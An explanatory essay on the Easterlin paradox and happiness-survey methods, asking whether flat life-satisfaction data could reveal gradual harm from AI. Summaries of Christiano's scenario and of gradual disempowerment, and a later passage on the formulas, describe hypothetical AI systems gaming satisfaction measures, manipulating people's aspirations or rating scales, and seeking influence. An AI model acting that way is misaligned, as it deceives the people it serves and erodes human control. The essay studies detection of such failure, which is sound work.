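# The Easterlin Paradox, Rising Aspirations and Wellbeing Data as a Test of Gradual AI Failure

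## What happiness surveys measure and what the Easterlin paradox says

The Easterlin paradox is that countries whose incomes grow faster do not reliably become happier faster over the long run, even though, at any one time, richer people report being happier than poorer people and people in richer countries report being happier than people in poorer ones. Economists have argued about this for fifty years, mainly because of what it implies about economic growth. It also bears on the newer question of whether people's survey answers about their lives would change if artificial intelligence (AI) were slowly making those lives worse or better. If decades of rising income can barely change those answers, a slow loss might barely change them too.

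### The questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, recommends wording for official surveys. The main question in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) is about life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of their life: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents pick a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". According to the OECD, close to 90% of its member states now collect life satisfaction data.

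The other common question is the Cantril ladder, named after Hadley Cantril, who published a study of people's hopes and fears in 1965. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) reproduces the script. Cantril's interviewers first asked people to describe their hopes for the future, then their worries. They then showed them a picture of a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top was the best life they could imagine for themselves and the bottom was the worst, and asked which step they were on at present. Respondents therefore define both ends of the scale themselves, so a 7 in 1960 and a 7 today are relative to different imagined lives. Easterlin saw this as an advantage because each person judges their own feelings. He compared it to an election poll, where the totals are meaningful even though voters apply different criteria.

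The OECD has a separate module on daily feelings, which asks how happy, worried, calm or sad a person felt yesterday, on a scale from not at all to all of the time. A single day may be atypical, so the OECD advises against using the module in samples of fewer than 2,000 people. The life satisfaction question asks for a considered judgement rather than a report of present mood. The Easterlin paradox concerns only these overall judgements. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2022) prefer them because they correlate more closely with life circumstances, especially income, and so give the paradox a harder test.

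Answers to happiness surveys are steady over short periods. Gallup polled Americans twice within two weeks in September 1956, and 53% called themselves "very happy" in one poll and 52% in the other. But the answers are sensitive to wording. In March 1957, 53% of Gallup's respondents chose "very happy" when the next option down was "fairly happy". That spring the National Opinion Research Center offered "pretty happy" as the middle option, and only 35% chose "very happy". Question order also matters. In some rounds of the World Values Survey, a question about household finances came just before the one about life satisfaction, and researchers have to adjust for it. A change of a few points between two surveys therefore means little unless the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

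Studying slow change requires long data series, and few exist. The country counts in the table include only countries whose data Easterlin and O'Connor found usable for trends, with data up to 2019.

| Survey | Begins | Coverage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup polls in Easterlin's 1974 paper | 1946 | United States | Happiness, three answers |
| General Social Survey | 1972 | United States | Happiness, three answers |
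| Eurobarometer | Early 1970s | European Union members | Life satisfaction, four answers |
| European Values Study and World Values Survey | 1981 | 67 countries | Life satisfaction, 1 to 10 |
| Gallup World Poll | 2005 | 123 countries | Cantril ladder, 0 to 10 |

The Gallup World Poll has the widest reach and the shortest history. Its ladder question may also make respondents think more about power and wealth than the life satisfaction question does, which could make happiness look more closely tied to GDP than it is.

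### Easterlin's finding of 1974

Richard Easterlin (1926–2024) was an American economist who earned a degree in engineering and then a doctorate under Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of gross domestic product (GDP). According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2026), he came across happiness research at a centre for behavioural science at Stanford, when economists distrusted what people said about themselves and preferred to study what they did. Another economist, Moses Abramovitz, coined the name "Easterlin paradox" in 1979. Kelsey O'Connor, who wrote the memoir, was Easterlin's student and later his co-author. O'Connor also wrote the recent review that sets out the modern definition, which means much of that definition comes from people who defend the paradox.

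The 1974 paper used thirty surveys from nineteen countries, eleven of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In every survey, the highest-status group in the country was happier on average than the lowest-status group. In the United States in December 1970, 56% of people with incomes of $15,000 or more called themselves very happy, compared with 29% of people with incomes below $3,000.

The pattern was weak between countries. In Cantril's data, ten of the fourteen countries had average ratings within 1.1 points of each other, although their incomes varied about tenfold. Within a typical country, the gap between high-status and low-status groups was nearly 2 points. Easterlin concluded that a link between national income and national happiness was "uncertain".

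Easterlin had data on change over time for only one country, the United States. The share of Americans who called themselves very happy rose from 39% in April 1946 to 53% in March 1957, then fell to 43% by December 1970. Easterlin saw "a noticeable swing, but little indication of any net trend up or down". Gallup had reported a rise over the same quarter century, apparently because it compared only the first poll with the last. Ten polls from one country are thin evidence, and Easterlin warned against strong conclusions. The pollsters also changed the wording of the lowest answer in the last three polls, so he relied on the "very happy" share.

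### The modern definition

The claim changed as data accumulated. Easterlin added other countries in 1995, including Japan with figures from 1958 to 1987, and he and various co-authors added developing countries from 2010 on. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, now treats it as agreed that national income and national happiness are linked at a given moment, which Easterlin had once doubted. The claim about time now concerns long-run trends across many countries rather than whether happiness stayed flat in one country, and it holds that growth in happiness and growth in income show no meaningful correlation.

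The test has three steps. For each country the researcher fits a straight line to the happiness scores and takes its slope, in points per year. The researcher then calculates the average annual growth of real GDP per head over the same years. Finally, the researcher checks across countries whether faster growth goes with a steeper slope. In symbols, with *h* for the happiness slope and *g* for the growth rate of country *c*:

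*h*<sub>c</sub> = *a* + *b* × *g*<sub>c</sub> + error

The paradox is the claim that *b* is statistically indistinguishable from zero and too small to matter. Critics still contest it.

Summaries often get two consequences of this definition wrong. First, happiness can rise, even in most countries, without contradicting the paradox, so long as it rises no faster where the economy grows faster. O'Connor reports that most countries with long series do show some increase. Second, recessions don't refute the paradox, because the changes in happiness they bring are movements around a trend. American happiness, for example, fell to the lowest level on record during the recession of 2007–2009 and then improved with the economy. Easterlin and O'Connor leave out series shorter than twelve years so as not to mistake a boom or a slump for a trend.

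A more common misreading of the paradox is that money makes people happier only until they have enough. The evidence for such a threshold comes mostly from comparing rich and poor people, or rich and poor countries, at one moment. If the threshold also applied to change over time, happiness should rise steeply as poor countries grow, but O'Connor finds no such pattern. Across 71 less developed countries, the relation between economic growth and the trend in happiness was smaller than in developed countries, and it was not statistically significant in either group. By O'Connor's figures, Nigeria's GDP per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell, and in India satisfaction stagnated through years of rapid growth.

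The case is not conclusive. Satisfaction did rise with GDP in South Africa and Russia. O'Connor attributes this to the end of apartheid and the transition from communism, a plausible explanation, but one made after the fact. Another study that O'Connor cites found a stronger short-run relation between GDP and satisfaction in low-income countries. Still, the threshold is a separate hypothesis from the paradox. The difference matters for AI because the threshold hypothesis, unlike the paradox itself, would imply that flat satisfaction in a rich country means people already have enough and further gains are wasted on them.

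### Gradual AI failure

Gradual AI failure is a slow loss of human control or welfare, without a single catastrophe, as AI systems pursue imperfect measures of what people want or gain influence. *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gave an early account. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps those that raise a measurable quantity, so it helps people pursue goals they can measure quickly much more than it helps with other goals. Christiano contrasts improving a person's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life. In this account, people at first notice and fix faulty measures, but the system later becomes too complex for them to do so. There may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer. In the second part of the essay, some systems come to seek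 influence for its own sake. They gain it early on by being useful, for example by helping people feel happy, and this scenario can end in sudden breakdown. Christiano added in the discussion below the essay that the slow phase could last perhaps on the order of a year, which would be too short for a method that needs twelve years of data to detect.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any AI system seeking it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and so does people's power to object. The paper distinguishes relative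 from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Apparent prosperity could hide this shift, and quality of life need not fall below today's level. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

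### Two inferences from a flat line

Suppose AI spreads through a country for ten years and average life satisfaction does not change. Someone could infer that AI is doing no harm, since people report being as satisfied as before, or that its benefits are hollow, since people report being no happier.

Both depend on two links. A change in circumstances has to alter felt satisfaction, meaning how satisfied people actually are, and a change in felt satisfaction has to alter the number they give. The first link breaks if people adapt to what they have or judge it against what others have, and the survey then hides a change in circumstances. The second breaks if the numbers come to mean something different to people, and the survey then hides a change in felt satisfaction.

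It is a mistake to infer "no harm" if people lower their standards as their lives get worse. Easterlin thought something like this was possible. He called the 1974 results "a testimony to the adaptability of mankind", since people seem able to make something of what looks like "a sorry lot". But he based that remark on comparisons between countries and on years of growth, not on observations of people losing what they had. The American slump of 2007–2009 shows that a sharp loss can show up clearly in surveys. Whether a slow loss also shows up is an empirical question.

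People may also not consider a loss of human control when they judge their own happiness. When Cantril asked Americans around 1960 about their hopes, 65% mentioned economic matters, 48% health and 47% family. Only 2% mentioned politics. Easterlin considered the idea that power makes the rich happier, and set it aside partly because respondents rarely mentioned it. These figures are old, and people may value a say in how their society runs without mentioning it to an interviewer. Even so, people could probably lose much of their political or economic influence gradually before the average answer changed, unless the loss first reduced their income, health or security. If AI systems learned to raise reported satisfaction directly, as in Christiano's example, even a rise in the average would be little reassurance.

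Easterlin's analogy with height shows that the inference to "hollow" benefits also has a weak point. If Americans and Indians in 1970 had been asked whether they were very tall, fairly tall or not very tall, their answers would probably have been similar, because people compare themselves with those around them, even though the Americans were taller. Easterlin added that happiness, unlike height, can be measured only by the person's own feelings. So if AI improved people's health or income and they felt no more satisfied, "hollow" would fairly describe the effect on satisfaction, but not the longer life or the shorter working week. If they felt more satisfied but gave the same number in a survey, "hollow" would be false. Unchanged satisfaction scores in one country also can't show what would have happened there without AI, since a gain from AI may have offset a loss from something else.

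Anyone who takes steady survey answers as proof that AI does no harm must also take them as proof that it does no good, unless there is evidence that people adjust to losses differently from gains.

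## Theory: why reported satisfaction can stay flat while lives change

Reported satisfaction could stay steady while people's lives change a great deal for at least four reasons. People may judge their circumstances against what they have become used to, or against what others have. They may come to use the answer scale differently. Or real harms and gains may offset each other. All four could hide a loss as well as a gain.

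### Comparing with one's own past and with other people

In *Explaining happiness* (2003), Easterlin proposed that happiness depends on the gap between what people aspire to and what they have in each part of life that matters to them, such as money, family and health. If aspirations rise as much as income, adaptation is complete, so the gap stays the same and so does happiness. If aspirations change less than circumstances, adaptation is incomplete and the effect on happiness lasts, as with the rise after a happy marriage or the fall after a divorce.

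Easterlin thought that people adapt completely to changes in income but not to changes in health or marriage. If so, a slow loss of income could leave reported satisfaction unchanged, while a slow loss of health would lower it. But his evidence on material aspirations came from people who were acquiring more possessions, not losing them. He also had no data on people's health aspirations, and only suspected that they go on wanting good health as their own declines.

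Economists call the effect a hedonic treadmill when people compare themselves with their own past, and a positional treadmill when they compare themselves with others. *It's not the economy, stupid!* (Bartolini and Sarracino, 2014) describes adaptation theory as assuming that neither prosperity nor adversity affects happiness for long. This symmetry is an assumption, and it doesn't establish that people adapt to adversity as they do to prosperity.

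Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, put both kinds of comparison into one formula. They start from the textbook idea that people are better off with more income, and add a term for income relative to some reference:

*U* = *b*<sub>1</sub> ln(*y*) + *b*<sub>2</sub> ln(*y* / *r*) + *Z*

*U* is utility, or how well off a person is, which economists assume happiness scores reflect. *y* is the person's real income and *r* is the reference income. *Z* covers everything else, such as working hours and age. The weights *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> show how much absolute and relative income matter, and the logarithm, ln, makes equal percentage changes count equally.

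If one person's income changes by a factor *k* while the reference income stays the same, their utility changes by (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) ln(*k*). If everyone's income changes by the factor *k*, the relative term becomes ln(*ky* / *kr*), which equals ln(*y* / *r*), so it does not change and utility changes by only *b*<sub>1</sub> ln(*k*). A 20% pay cut for everyone therefore leaves the relative term unchanged, just as a 20% rise does. The more people care about relative income, the less a shared loss affects their satisfaction.

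If the absolute income term is a logarithm, doubling everyone's income adds the same amount to utility however rich they already are, which does not fit flat satisfaction in rich countries. Clark and colleagues therefore also use a version that replaces ln(*y*) with *y* / (*y* + *A*), where *A* is a positive constant, so the benefit of further growth shrinks towards zero as income rises. In this version, halving an income lowers utility by more than doubling it raises utility. With illustrative values of 10,000 for *A* and 40,000 for income, the term equals 0.80. Doubling the income adds 0.09, while halving it subtracts 0.13. So a rich country that gained little satisfaction from growth could still lose a noticeable amount if its income fell far enough.

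Whether people notice a loss also depends on who shares it. Clark and colleagues consider a further term for a country's average income relative to that of a wider group of countries, such as Europe. People would then notice if their country fell behind its neighbours, but not if all the countries declined together. AI that spread everywhere at once could cause such a shared decline.

Clark and colleagues point out that a wider spread of incomes within a country lowers average happiness, even when average income holds steady, if rising above the norm adds less satisfaction than falling below it takes away. An AI boom that enriched a few people could therefore reduce average satisfaction if everyone else compared themselves with those few, but it might not if they kept comparing themselves with neighbours in the same position. For this reason, people could fail to notice the relative disempowerment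 that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which they keep their wealth but lose their share of economic influence.

The same formula covers adaptation if *r* is the person's own past income. Clark and colleagues give the example of a reference income that averages the previous three years. A rise in income then has an effect of *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> at first, but only *b*<sub>1</sub> after three years. If *b*<sub>1</sub> is zero, a single rise brings no lasting benefit, and people can stay happier only if their income keeps rising. In that case, someone whose income falls by 1% every year is always about 2% below their three-year average, so they stay dissatisfied but are no more dissatisfied in the tenth year than in the fourth.

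### Harms that offset gains

Satisfaction could also stay flat even if nobody's standards changed, because something else got worse while incomes rose. Clark and colleagues suggest pollution, weaker social ties and working hours. People would feel both the harm and the gain, and the flat average would be an accurate measure of the net effect. For example, someone whose pay rose because of AI but who saw less of their friends might be as satisfied as before.

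Rafael Di Tella and Robert MacCulloch looked for such offsetting harms in 23 years of European data and 28 years of American data. As Clark and colleagues recount, they took account of life expectancy, sulphur oxide emissions, unemployment, inflation, working hours, divorce, crime and income inequality. Most of these had the expected relation to life satisfaction, but most had also improved over the period, so including them made it harder to explain why satisfaction had not risen.

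Social capital, meaning the networks and shared norms that help people cooperate, may be a better candidate. Bartolini and Sarracino compared trends over at least 15 years in 27 countries, excluding those in transition from communism. Trends in social capital largely predicted trends in wellbeing, but trends in GDP did not. Over two-year periods, GDP mattered more and social capital less.

Bartolini and Sarracino used a crude long-run measure of social capital, which was whether a person belonged to at least one group or association. They also warn that the correlation may not be causal. Even if social ties do drive satisfaction, they explain flat satisfaction only where they weakened as incomes rose. Still, researchers can investigate an offset more easily than a change in aspirations, because they can measure income, health and friendship separately and see which changed.

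### When the answer scale moves

Up to this point, the number a person gives has been an accurate report of how they feel. It need not be, because the scale has no fixed unit and a 7 may come to mean something different as the world changes. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, separate this possibility from the hedonic treadmill with two equations:

Hedonic treadmill: *LS* = *f*(*h*(*c*, *a*))

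Rescaling: *LS* = *f*(*h*(*c*), *a*)

*LS* is the life satisfaction a person reports. *c* is their circumstances, such as income, and *a* is their aspiration level. *h* is felt satisfaction, although in the earlier equation it was the trend in happiness. *f* is the rule the person uses to turn that feeling into a number on the scale.

The equations differ only in where *a* appears. On the treadmill, aspirations affect how satisfied a person is, so higher aspirations make the same life feel worse. Under rescaling, satisfaction depends only on circumstances, and aspirations affect only the number the person chooses. When life improves, people on the treadmill become harder to satisfy, while people who rescale become more satisfied but grade their lives more strictly. These changes reverse when life gets worse, so people who rescale become less satisfied but grade more leniently.

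Rescaling is especially plausible for the Cantril ladder. Prati and Senik cite the economist Angus Deaton, who expected people's idea of the best possible life to move up as living standards rise. They also cite Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger's point that people whose aspirations adjust to the pleasure they normally feel might eventually report no more satisfaction than before, even though they feel better.

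Prati and Senik make the idea precise with a simple formula:

*LS* = (*h* − *k*) / *d*

Here *k* is how far the scale has shifted and *d* is how far it has stretched, compared with a starting year in which *k* = 0 and *d* = 1. Suppose a person's felt satisfaction is 8. If the scale stretches by 10%, they report 7.3. If it shifts up by 2 instead, they report 6. The formula also applies to losses, so if felt satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 and the scale shifts down by 1 (*k* = −1), the person still reports 7.

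The two models can produce the same series of answers. Prati and Senik write that no study has definitively separated them, and they see no reason why both could not be true. Both can also explain why people tend to rate an earlier period of their lives lower than they did at the time. In the treadmill model, people judge their old circumstances by their new aspirations, while in the rescaling model, they remember the old feeling but rate it on the new scale. Prati and Senik use these recalled ratings to correct for rescaling, but their correction assumes the rescaling model, so it cannot show that the model is right.

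The table applies each mechanism to a slow loss of circumstances that everyone shares.

| Mechanism | What happens to felt satisfaction | What a flat line hides |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirations follow one's own past | Falls a little, then steadies | Worse circumstances |
| Comparison with others | Changes only through absolute income | Worse circumstances |
| Rescaling | Falls | Worse circumstances and lower felt satisfaction |
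| Offsetting gain | Stays the same overall | The separate loss and gain |

A loss of human control could go unnoticed even if none of these mechanisms operates. If control is not among the circumstances, *c*, that affect how satisfied people are, losing it does not change *h*, and neither correcting the scale nor measuring aspirations would reveal the loss.

The equations also show how an AI system could raise reported satisfaction, as in Christiano's example, without improving anyone's circumstances. In the treadmill model, it could do this by lowering people's aspirations, and in the rescaling model, by making them rate their lives more leniently.

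### An illustration: sudden and slow losses

How much a loss shows up depends on its speed as well as its size. Take an invented example in which a person's circumstances and aspirations both start at 100. Each year aspirations close a share *L* of the gap between them and circumstances, and satisfaction depends on this year's circumstances minus last year's aspirations. With *t* for the year:

satisfaction<sub>t</sub> = *c*<sub>t</sub> − *a*<sub>t−1</sub>

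*a*<sub>t</sub> = *a*<sub>t−1</sub> + *L* × (*c*<sub>t</sub> − *a*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Let *L* be 0.5, so that aspirations close half the gap each year. If circumstances suddenly fall from 100 to 60, satisfaction falls by 40 in the first year, and the shortfall then halves every year as the person gets used to the new life. If circumstances instead fall by 2 units a year for 20 years, they also end at 60, but the shortfall in satisfaction never exceeds 4.

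The reason is that aspirations soon fall as fast as circumstances do. If circumstances fall by *g* a year, and aspirations fall by *L* times the gap between the two, they fall at the same rate when the gap equals *g* / *L*. Here that is 2 / 0.5, or 4.

| Year | Shortfall after a sudden loss of 40 (*L* = 0.5) | Shortfall from losing 2 a year (*L* = 0.5) | Shortfall from losing 2 a year (*L* = 0.2) |
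|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.9 |

With *L* = 0.5, the reported satisfaction of people going through the slow loss would fall slightly in the first few years and then stay almost flat while their circumstances kept getting worse. If the loss stopped after 20 years, their satisfaction would recover, even though they had regained nothing.

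The sudden loss causes intense dissatisfaction for a short time, while the slow loss causes mild dissatisfaction for two decades. The yearly shortfalls, including those during the recovery, add up to 80 in both cases. Anyone who cares about the total should consider the two losses equally bad, although a survey is much more likely to miss the slow one.

By the same arithmetic, a gain of 2 units a year raises satisfaction by at most 4, however long it continues. So if people adapt to gains and losses at the same speed, nearly flat satisfaction is as consistent with 20 years of decline as with 20 years of improvement.

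Whether a loss counts as slow here depends on how fast people's aspirations adapt. If circumstances fell by 40 units in two years instead of 20 years, the shortfall would reach 30 units. Christiano suggested that the slow phase of his scenario might last about a year. If that phase noticeably damaged people's circumstances, their aspirations might not keep up, and the damage would show in reported satisfaction.

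Suppose people adapt to losses more slowly, with *L* = 0.2 for losses and 0.5 for gains. Losing 2 units a year would then eventually lower satisfaction by 2 / 0.2, or 10 units, while gaining 2 a year would raise it by only 4. If half the population gained 2 units a year and the other half lost 2, average circumstances would not change, but average satisfaction would settle 3 units lower. Flat average satisfaction would therefore be stronger evidence against a steady loss than against a steady gain of the same size. Clark and colleagues cite a British study suggesting that people do adapt less to falls in income than to rises.

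Loss aversion, the hypothesis that a loss lowers satisfaction by more than an equal gain raises it, could also break the symmetry. A gap of 4 below aspirations would then matter more than a gap of 4 above them, even if people adapted to both at the same speed. Clark and colleagues think annual surveys are too coarse to test this, because the test requires knowing exactly when incomes and reference incomes changed.

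The example also assumes that only the gap matters (*b*<sub>1</sub> = 0 in the formula of Clark and colleagues). If absolute circumstances matter too, satisfaction keeps falling for as long as circumstances do.

### Feeling satisfied and being well off

If welfare is just felt satisfaction, a flat line under the treadmill model can be taken more or less at face value. On this view, people who have less but feel as satisfied as before are no worse off, apart from any dissatisfaction along the way. Rescaling is a serious problem, though, because it hides changes in welfare itself. If welfare also includes health, freedom or what people are able to do, a flat line can hide changes in welfare under both models.

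The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the classic case for the wider view in *The Standard of Living* (1985). He described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with life because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen found it impossible to believe that such a person is doing well just because they are happy.

Sen considered happiness one of several valuable things. People can say without contradiction that they still value something they lack and that they have learnt to be happy without it. Sen also rejected income as the measure of living standards, since a poor man with a parasitic disease may eat more than an even poorer neighbour and still be worse nourished. He judged the standard of living by a person's functionings (what they manage to do and be, such as being well nourished) and capabilities (their ability to achieve those things).

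Sen also showed that judging by satisfaction and judging by preference can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a person's life has improved. Someone might rank all goods in the same order in two different years but get less satisfaction from each of them in the second year. If they have better goods in the second year, they are better off by their own ranking but may still be less satisfied. Rising aspirations could have this effect. The flat reported satisfaction in the Easterlin paradox would then accurately reflect how people felt, but it would not show that they were wrong to want the growth.

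Sen thought fulfilled desires were no more reliable a guide, because people with little hope may stop desiring what they cannot have. His examples include "the hopeless destitute" and "the tamed housewife". Such people may get the little they dare to want, but Sen did not consider this much of a success. They might value quite different things on "serious and fearless reflection".

The social theorist Jon Elster made a related argument in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable of the title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare means getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he could not have them, so it is hard to use his preference to justify keeping them from him. Elster called such preferences adaptive. The preface to a later edition adds that if people's preferences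 adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying preferences would not help in choosing between policies.

The same argument applies to a loss of human control. Suppose people were content to let AI systems run their government, but only because they had given up hope of having a say. Their contentment could not justify the arrangement, because the arrangement itself had caused that contentment.

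Brian Barry, a political philosopher, reviewed the book in the London Review of Books. Most people come to like what they can get and lose interest in what they can't, and Barry saw no reason why they shouldn't. He agreed that the fox is irrational, because it deceives itself about the grapes, but he thought the typical case was more innocent. His example was that people in 1850 had more taste for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people in 1750.

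Barry took those dates from Elster, who had asked whether the Industrial Revolution made life better. Elster argued that most people in 1750 and most people in 1850 might have preferred life in their own time, which leaves no common standard. Barry replied that hardly anyone was alive at both dates, and that it makes more sense to ask whether people were happier at one date than at the other. Objective measures avoid the problem of shifting preferences, but they can disagree with one another, as evidence in Sen's lectures shows. Between 1780 and 1820 the British death rate fell steadily while the material wealth of the working class hardly rose. Between 1820 and 1840 working-class wealth seems to have increased a little, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise.

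Elster's argument differs from Sen's, as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Elster is concerned with how a preference forms, while Sen is concerned with people whose satisfaction is out of line with their objectively poor condition. Only Sen's argument requires a view about what is good for people. Robeyns also warns that outsiders may see adaptation where there is none, because they mistake a lack of options for a lack of desire or fail to recognise a sensible compromise between different goods. She cites a review of the evidence from developing countries that found only limited support for the idea that deprived people adapt.

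Neither argument shows that people adapt to a loss. The fox never had the grapes, and most of Sen's examples are people who have long been deprived, although he also mentions "the broken unemployed", who had work and lost it. Over a long enough decline, however, the difference between losing something and never having had it may matter less. Clark and colleagues suggest that new generations may start out with higher aspirations than their parents had. After decades of slow loss, new generations might instead start out with lower ones, and average aspirations would then fall even if no individual adapted.

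## National trends: whether happiness rises with income growth

Economists disagree about whether satisfaction stays flat as incomes rise. Adaptation, comparison, rescaling and offsetting harms could each explain a flat trend. But if the critics of the Easterlin paradox are right, satisfaction has risen with income all along, and a long economic decline should lower reported satisfaction too.

### Japan and the United States

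Japan used to be the most persuasive case for the paradox. Its real income per head grew about fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet Easterlin found no improvement in average satisfaction in the government's surveys. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, had the original questions translated and found that the government had changed them three times. In 1964 the top answer changed from "generally satisfied with life now" to "completely satisfied", and the share choosing it fell from 18.3% to 4.4%. In 1970 a question about life at home became one about life as a whole, and in 1992 the wording changed again.

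Stevenson and Wolfers therefore split the data into four series. Satisfaction rose during the first two, rose more slowly from 1970 to 1991, and fell from 1992 to 2007, when growth stalled and unemployment climbed. They then joined the series by estimating how much each change in wording had shifted the answers. In the joined series, satisfaction rises with GDP, and unemployment explains most of the decline in the 1990s.

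The flat Japanese line is therefore poor evidence for the paradox, although Easterlin and O'Connor still present Japan from 1958 to 1987 as a flat case. The corrected line is not strong evidence against the paradox either, because the estimate relies on changes within each period, and the two periods of fastest growth lasted only six years each, half the minimum Easterlin later required.

The American series has held up better. After correcting for changes in question order, Stevenson and Wolfers found that happiness fell very slightly between 1972 and 2006, while real GDP per head rose by 93%. If happiness had followed income as closely as it does between people or countries, another 10% of Americans would have been "very happy" by 2006.

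They call the United States an exception and suggest that inequality helps explain it. Between 1972 and 2005, household income grew by 59% in the richest fifth but by only 15 to 20% in each of the three poorest fifths. If an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, such growth raises average happiness by less than the GDP figures imply.

The data only partly support this explanation. On Stevenson and Wolfers's scale, GDP growth should have raised happiness by 0.26. Family incomes reported in the happiness survey grew much more slowly than GDP, which lowers the expected rise to about 0.13. Allowing for inequality lowers it further, to 0.07. The actual change was −0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.02, which is still below the expected rise. With Prati and Senik's correction for rescaling, which a later section examines, the American happiness series rises instead.

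### Three ways to measure the effect of income

The critics' main argument does not depend on any one country. The formula of Clark and colleagues implies that people benefit from relative income when they get richer alone, but not when everyone in their country gets richer together. If relative income matters much, satisfaction should rise more steeply with income among people in the same country than it does between countries or within one country over time.

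Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, measured all three slopes, which they call gradients. They express wellbeing in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. One standard deviation is about 2.4 points on Gallup's 0 to 10 ladder. A gradient of 0.4 means that doubling income goes with a rise of about 0.28 standard deviations, or two thirds of a point on the ladder.

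The gradient was 0.22 to 0.28 between people in the same country. Sacks and colleagues think the true figure is 0.3 to 0.5, because surveys of current income pick up temporary changes that should matter less to people. Between countries, the gradient was 0.34 in the Gallup World Poll, 0.37 in the World Values Survey and 0.20 in a Pew Research Center survey. Over time, it was 0.51 in the World Values Survey and 0.17 in the Eurobarometer. Sacks and colleagues conclude that absolute income matters a great deal and relative income matters little.

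Differences between countries also provide a test of adaptation. Most countries that were rich in 1980 were still rich in 2006, so their people had decades to get used to it. If people adapted completely, those countries should have been no more satisfied than poor ones, but they were. Deaton (2008), in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, found the same pattern in 123 countries. Each doubling of GDP per head went with about 0.6 points more on the ladder, and the relationship did not disappear at high incomes.

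Easterlin replied that comparing countries at one point in time cannot show how growth affects happiness. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to protect workers and build welfare states, and these policies, rather than growth, may have made their people happier. Easterlin and O'Connor point out that such policies do not require great wealth. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s with a GDP per head below $4,000 in 2011 prices, and Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s at about $3,000.

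The evidence over time matters most, but it is the least secure part of the critics' case. When Sacks and colleagues compared the first and last surveys in each country, which were only about eleven years apart on average, the gradient was 0.47. It was between 0.5 and 0.7 across successive rounds of the World Values Survey, but between 0.2 and 0.4 across longer gaps. Sacks and colleagues acknowledge that either booms and slumps or slow adaptation could cause this pattern. A few countries also have a large influence. Without Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea, the first-to-last gradient falls to 0.26, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to rule out zero at the usual 5% level.

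Europe has longer data series. Easterlin had looked at nine countries up to 1989 and seen no clear pattern. With data up to 2007, Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction rose with GDP in all of them except Belgium. O'Connor objects that GDP nearly always grows in the long run, so any country where satisfaction also rises will seem to support Easterlin's critics. The better test is whether satisfaction rises more in countries that grow faster.

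### Long-run trends in up to 123 countries

Easterlin and O'Connor tested whether happiness rises faster in countries where income grows faster. In 54 countries from the European and World Values surveys, with an average of 28 years of data, one extra percentage point of annual growth was associated with happiness rising by an extra 0.001 points a year. In 96 countries from the Gallup World Poll, with an average of 14 years of data, the figure was 0.002. Neither figure is statistically different from zero. At those rates, a country that grew one percentage point faster would need 1,000 or 500 years, respectively, to gain one extra point of happiness. Their largest estimate, 0.01 for the former communist countries in the Gallup data, implies 100 years.

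An extra percentage point of annual growth takes about 70 years to make a country twice as rich as it would otherwise have been. By the arithmetic in Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?*, that extra doubling of income would add 0.07 points of happiness on the first estimate and 0.17 on the second. The same conversion turns the hundred-year estimate into 0.7 points per doubling, slightly more than Deaton's gap between countries. An effect that seems negligible when expressed as a hundred years is therefore as large as the one the critics propose, although the estimate applies only to a group of countries recovering from a collapse.

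A doubling of income spread over 70 years may not feel like a sudden doubling, since few people would live through all of it as adults. Defenders of the paradox have long argued that the effect of income growth on happiness shrinks as the period lengthens.

The two smaller estimates are also imprecise. Their standard errors imply a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.3 points per doubling of income in the values surveys and −0.3 to 0.5 in the Gallup data. Both ranges include zero, as the paradox requires, but they also include effects of about 0.3, which would be large enough to matter. The evidence therefore shows more clearly that the relationship is hard to detect than that it is trivial.

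Some of the imprecision comes from the surveys. According to Easterlin and O'Connor, asking about household finances just before life satisfaction lowers the average answer by almost half a point, which is more than most estimates of the gain from doubling income. They adjust for this, but some trends still look unreliable. In Jordan, life satisfaction rose by 0.054 points a year between 2001 and 2018 in the values surveys, while scores on the Gallup ladder fell by 0.091 a year between 2005 and 2019. The questions differ, but it is hard to believe that both trends are right.

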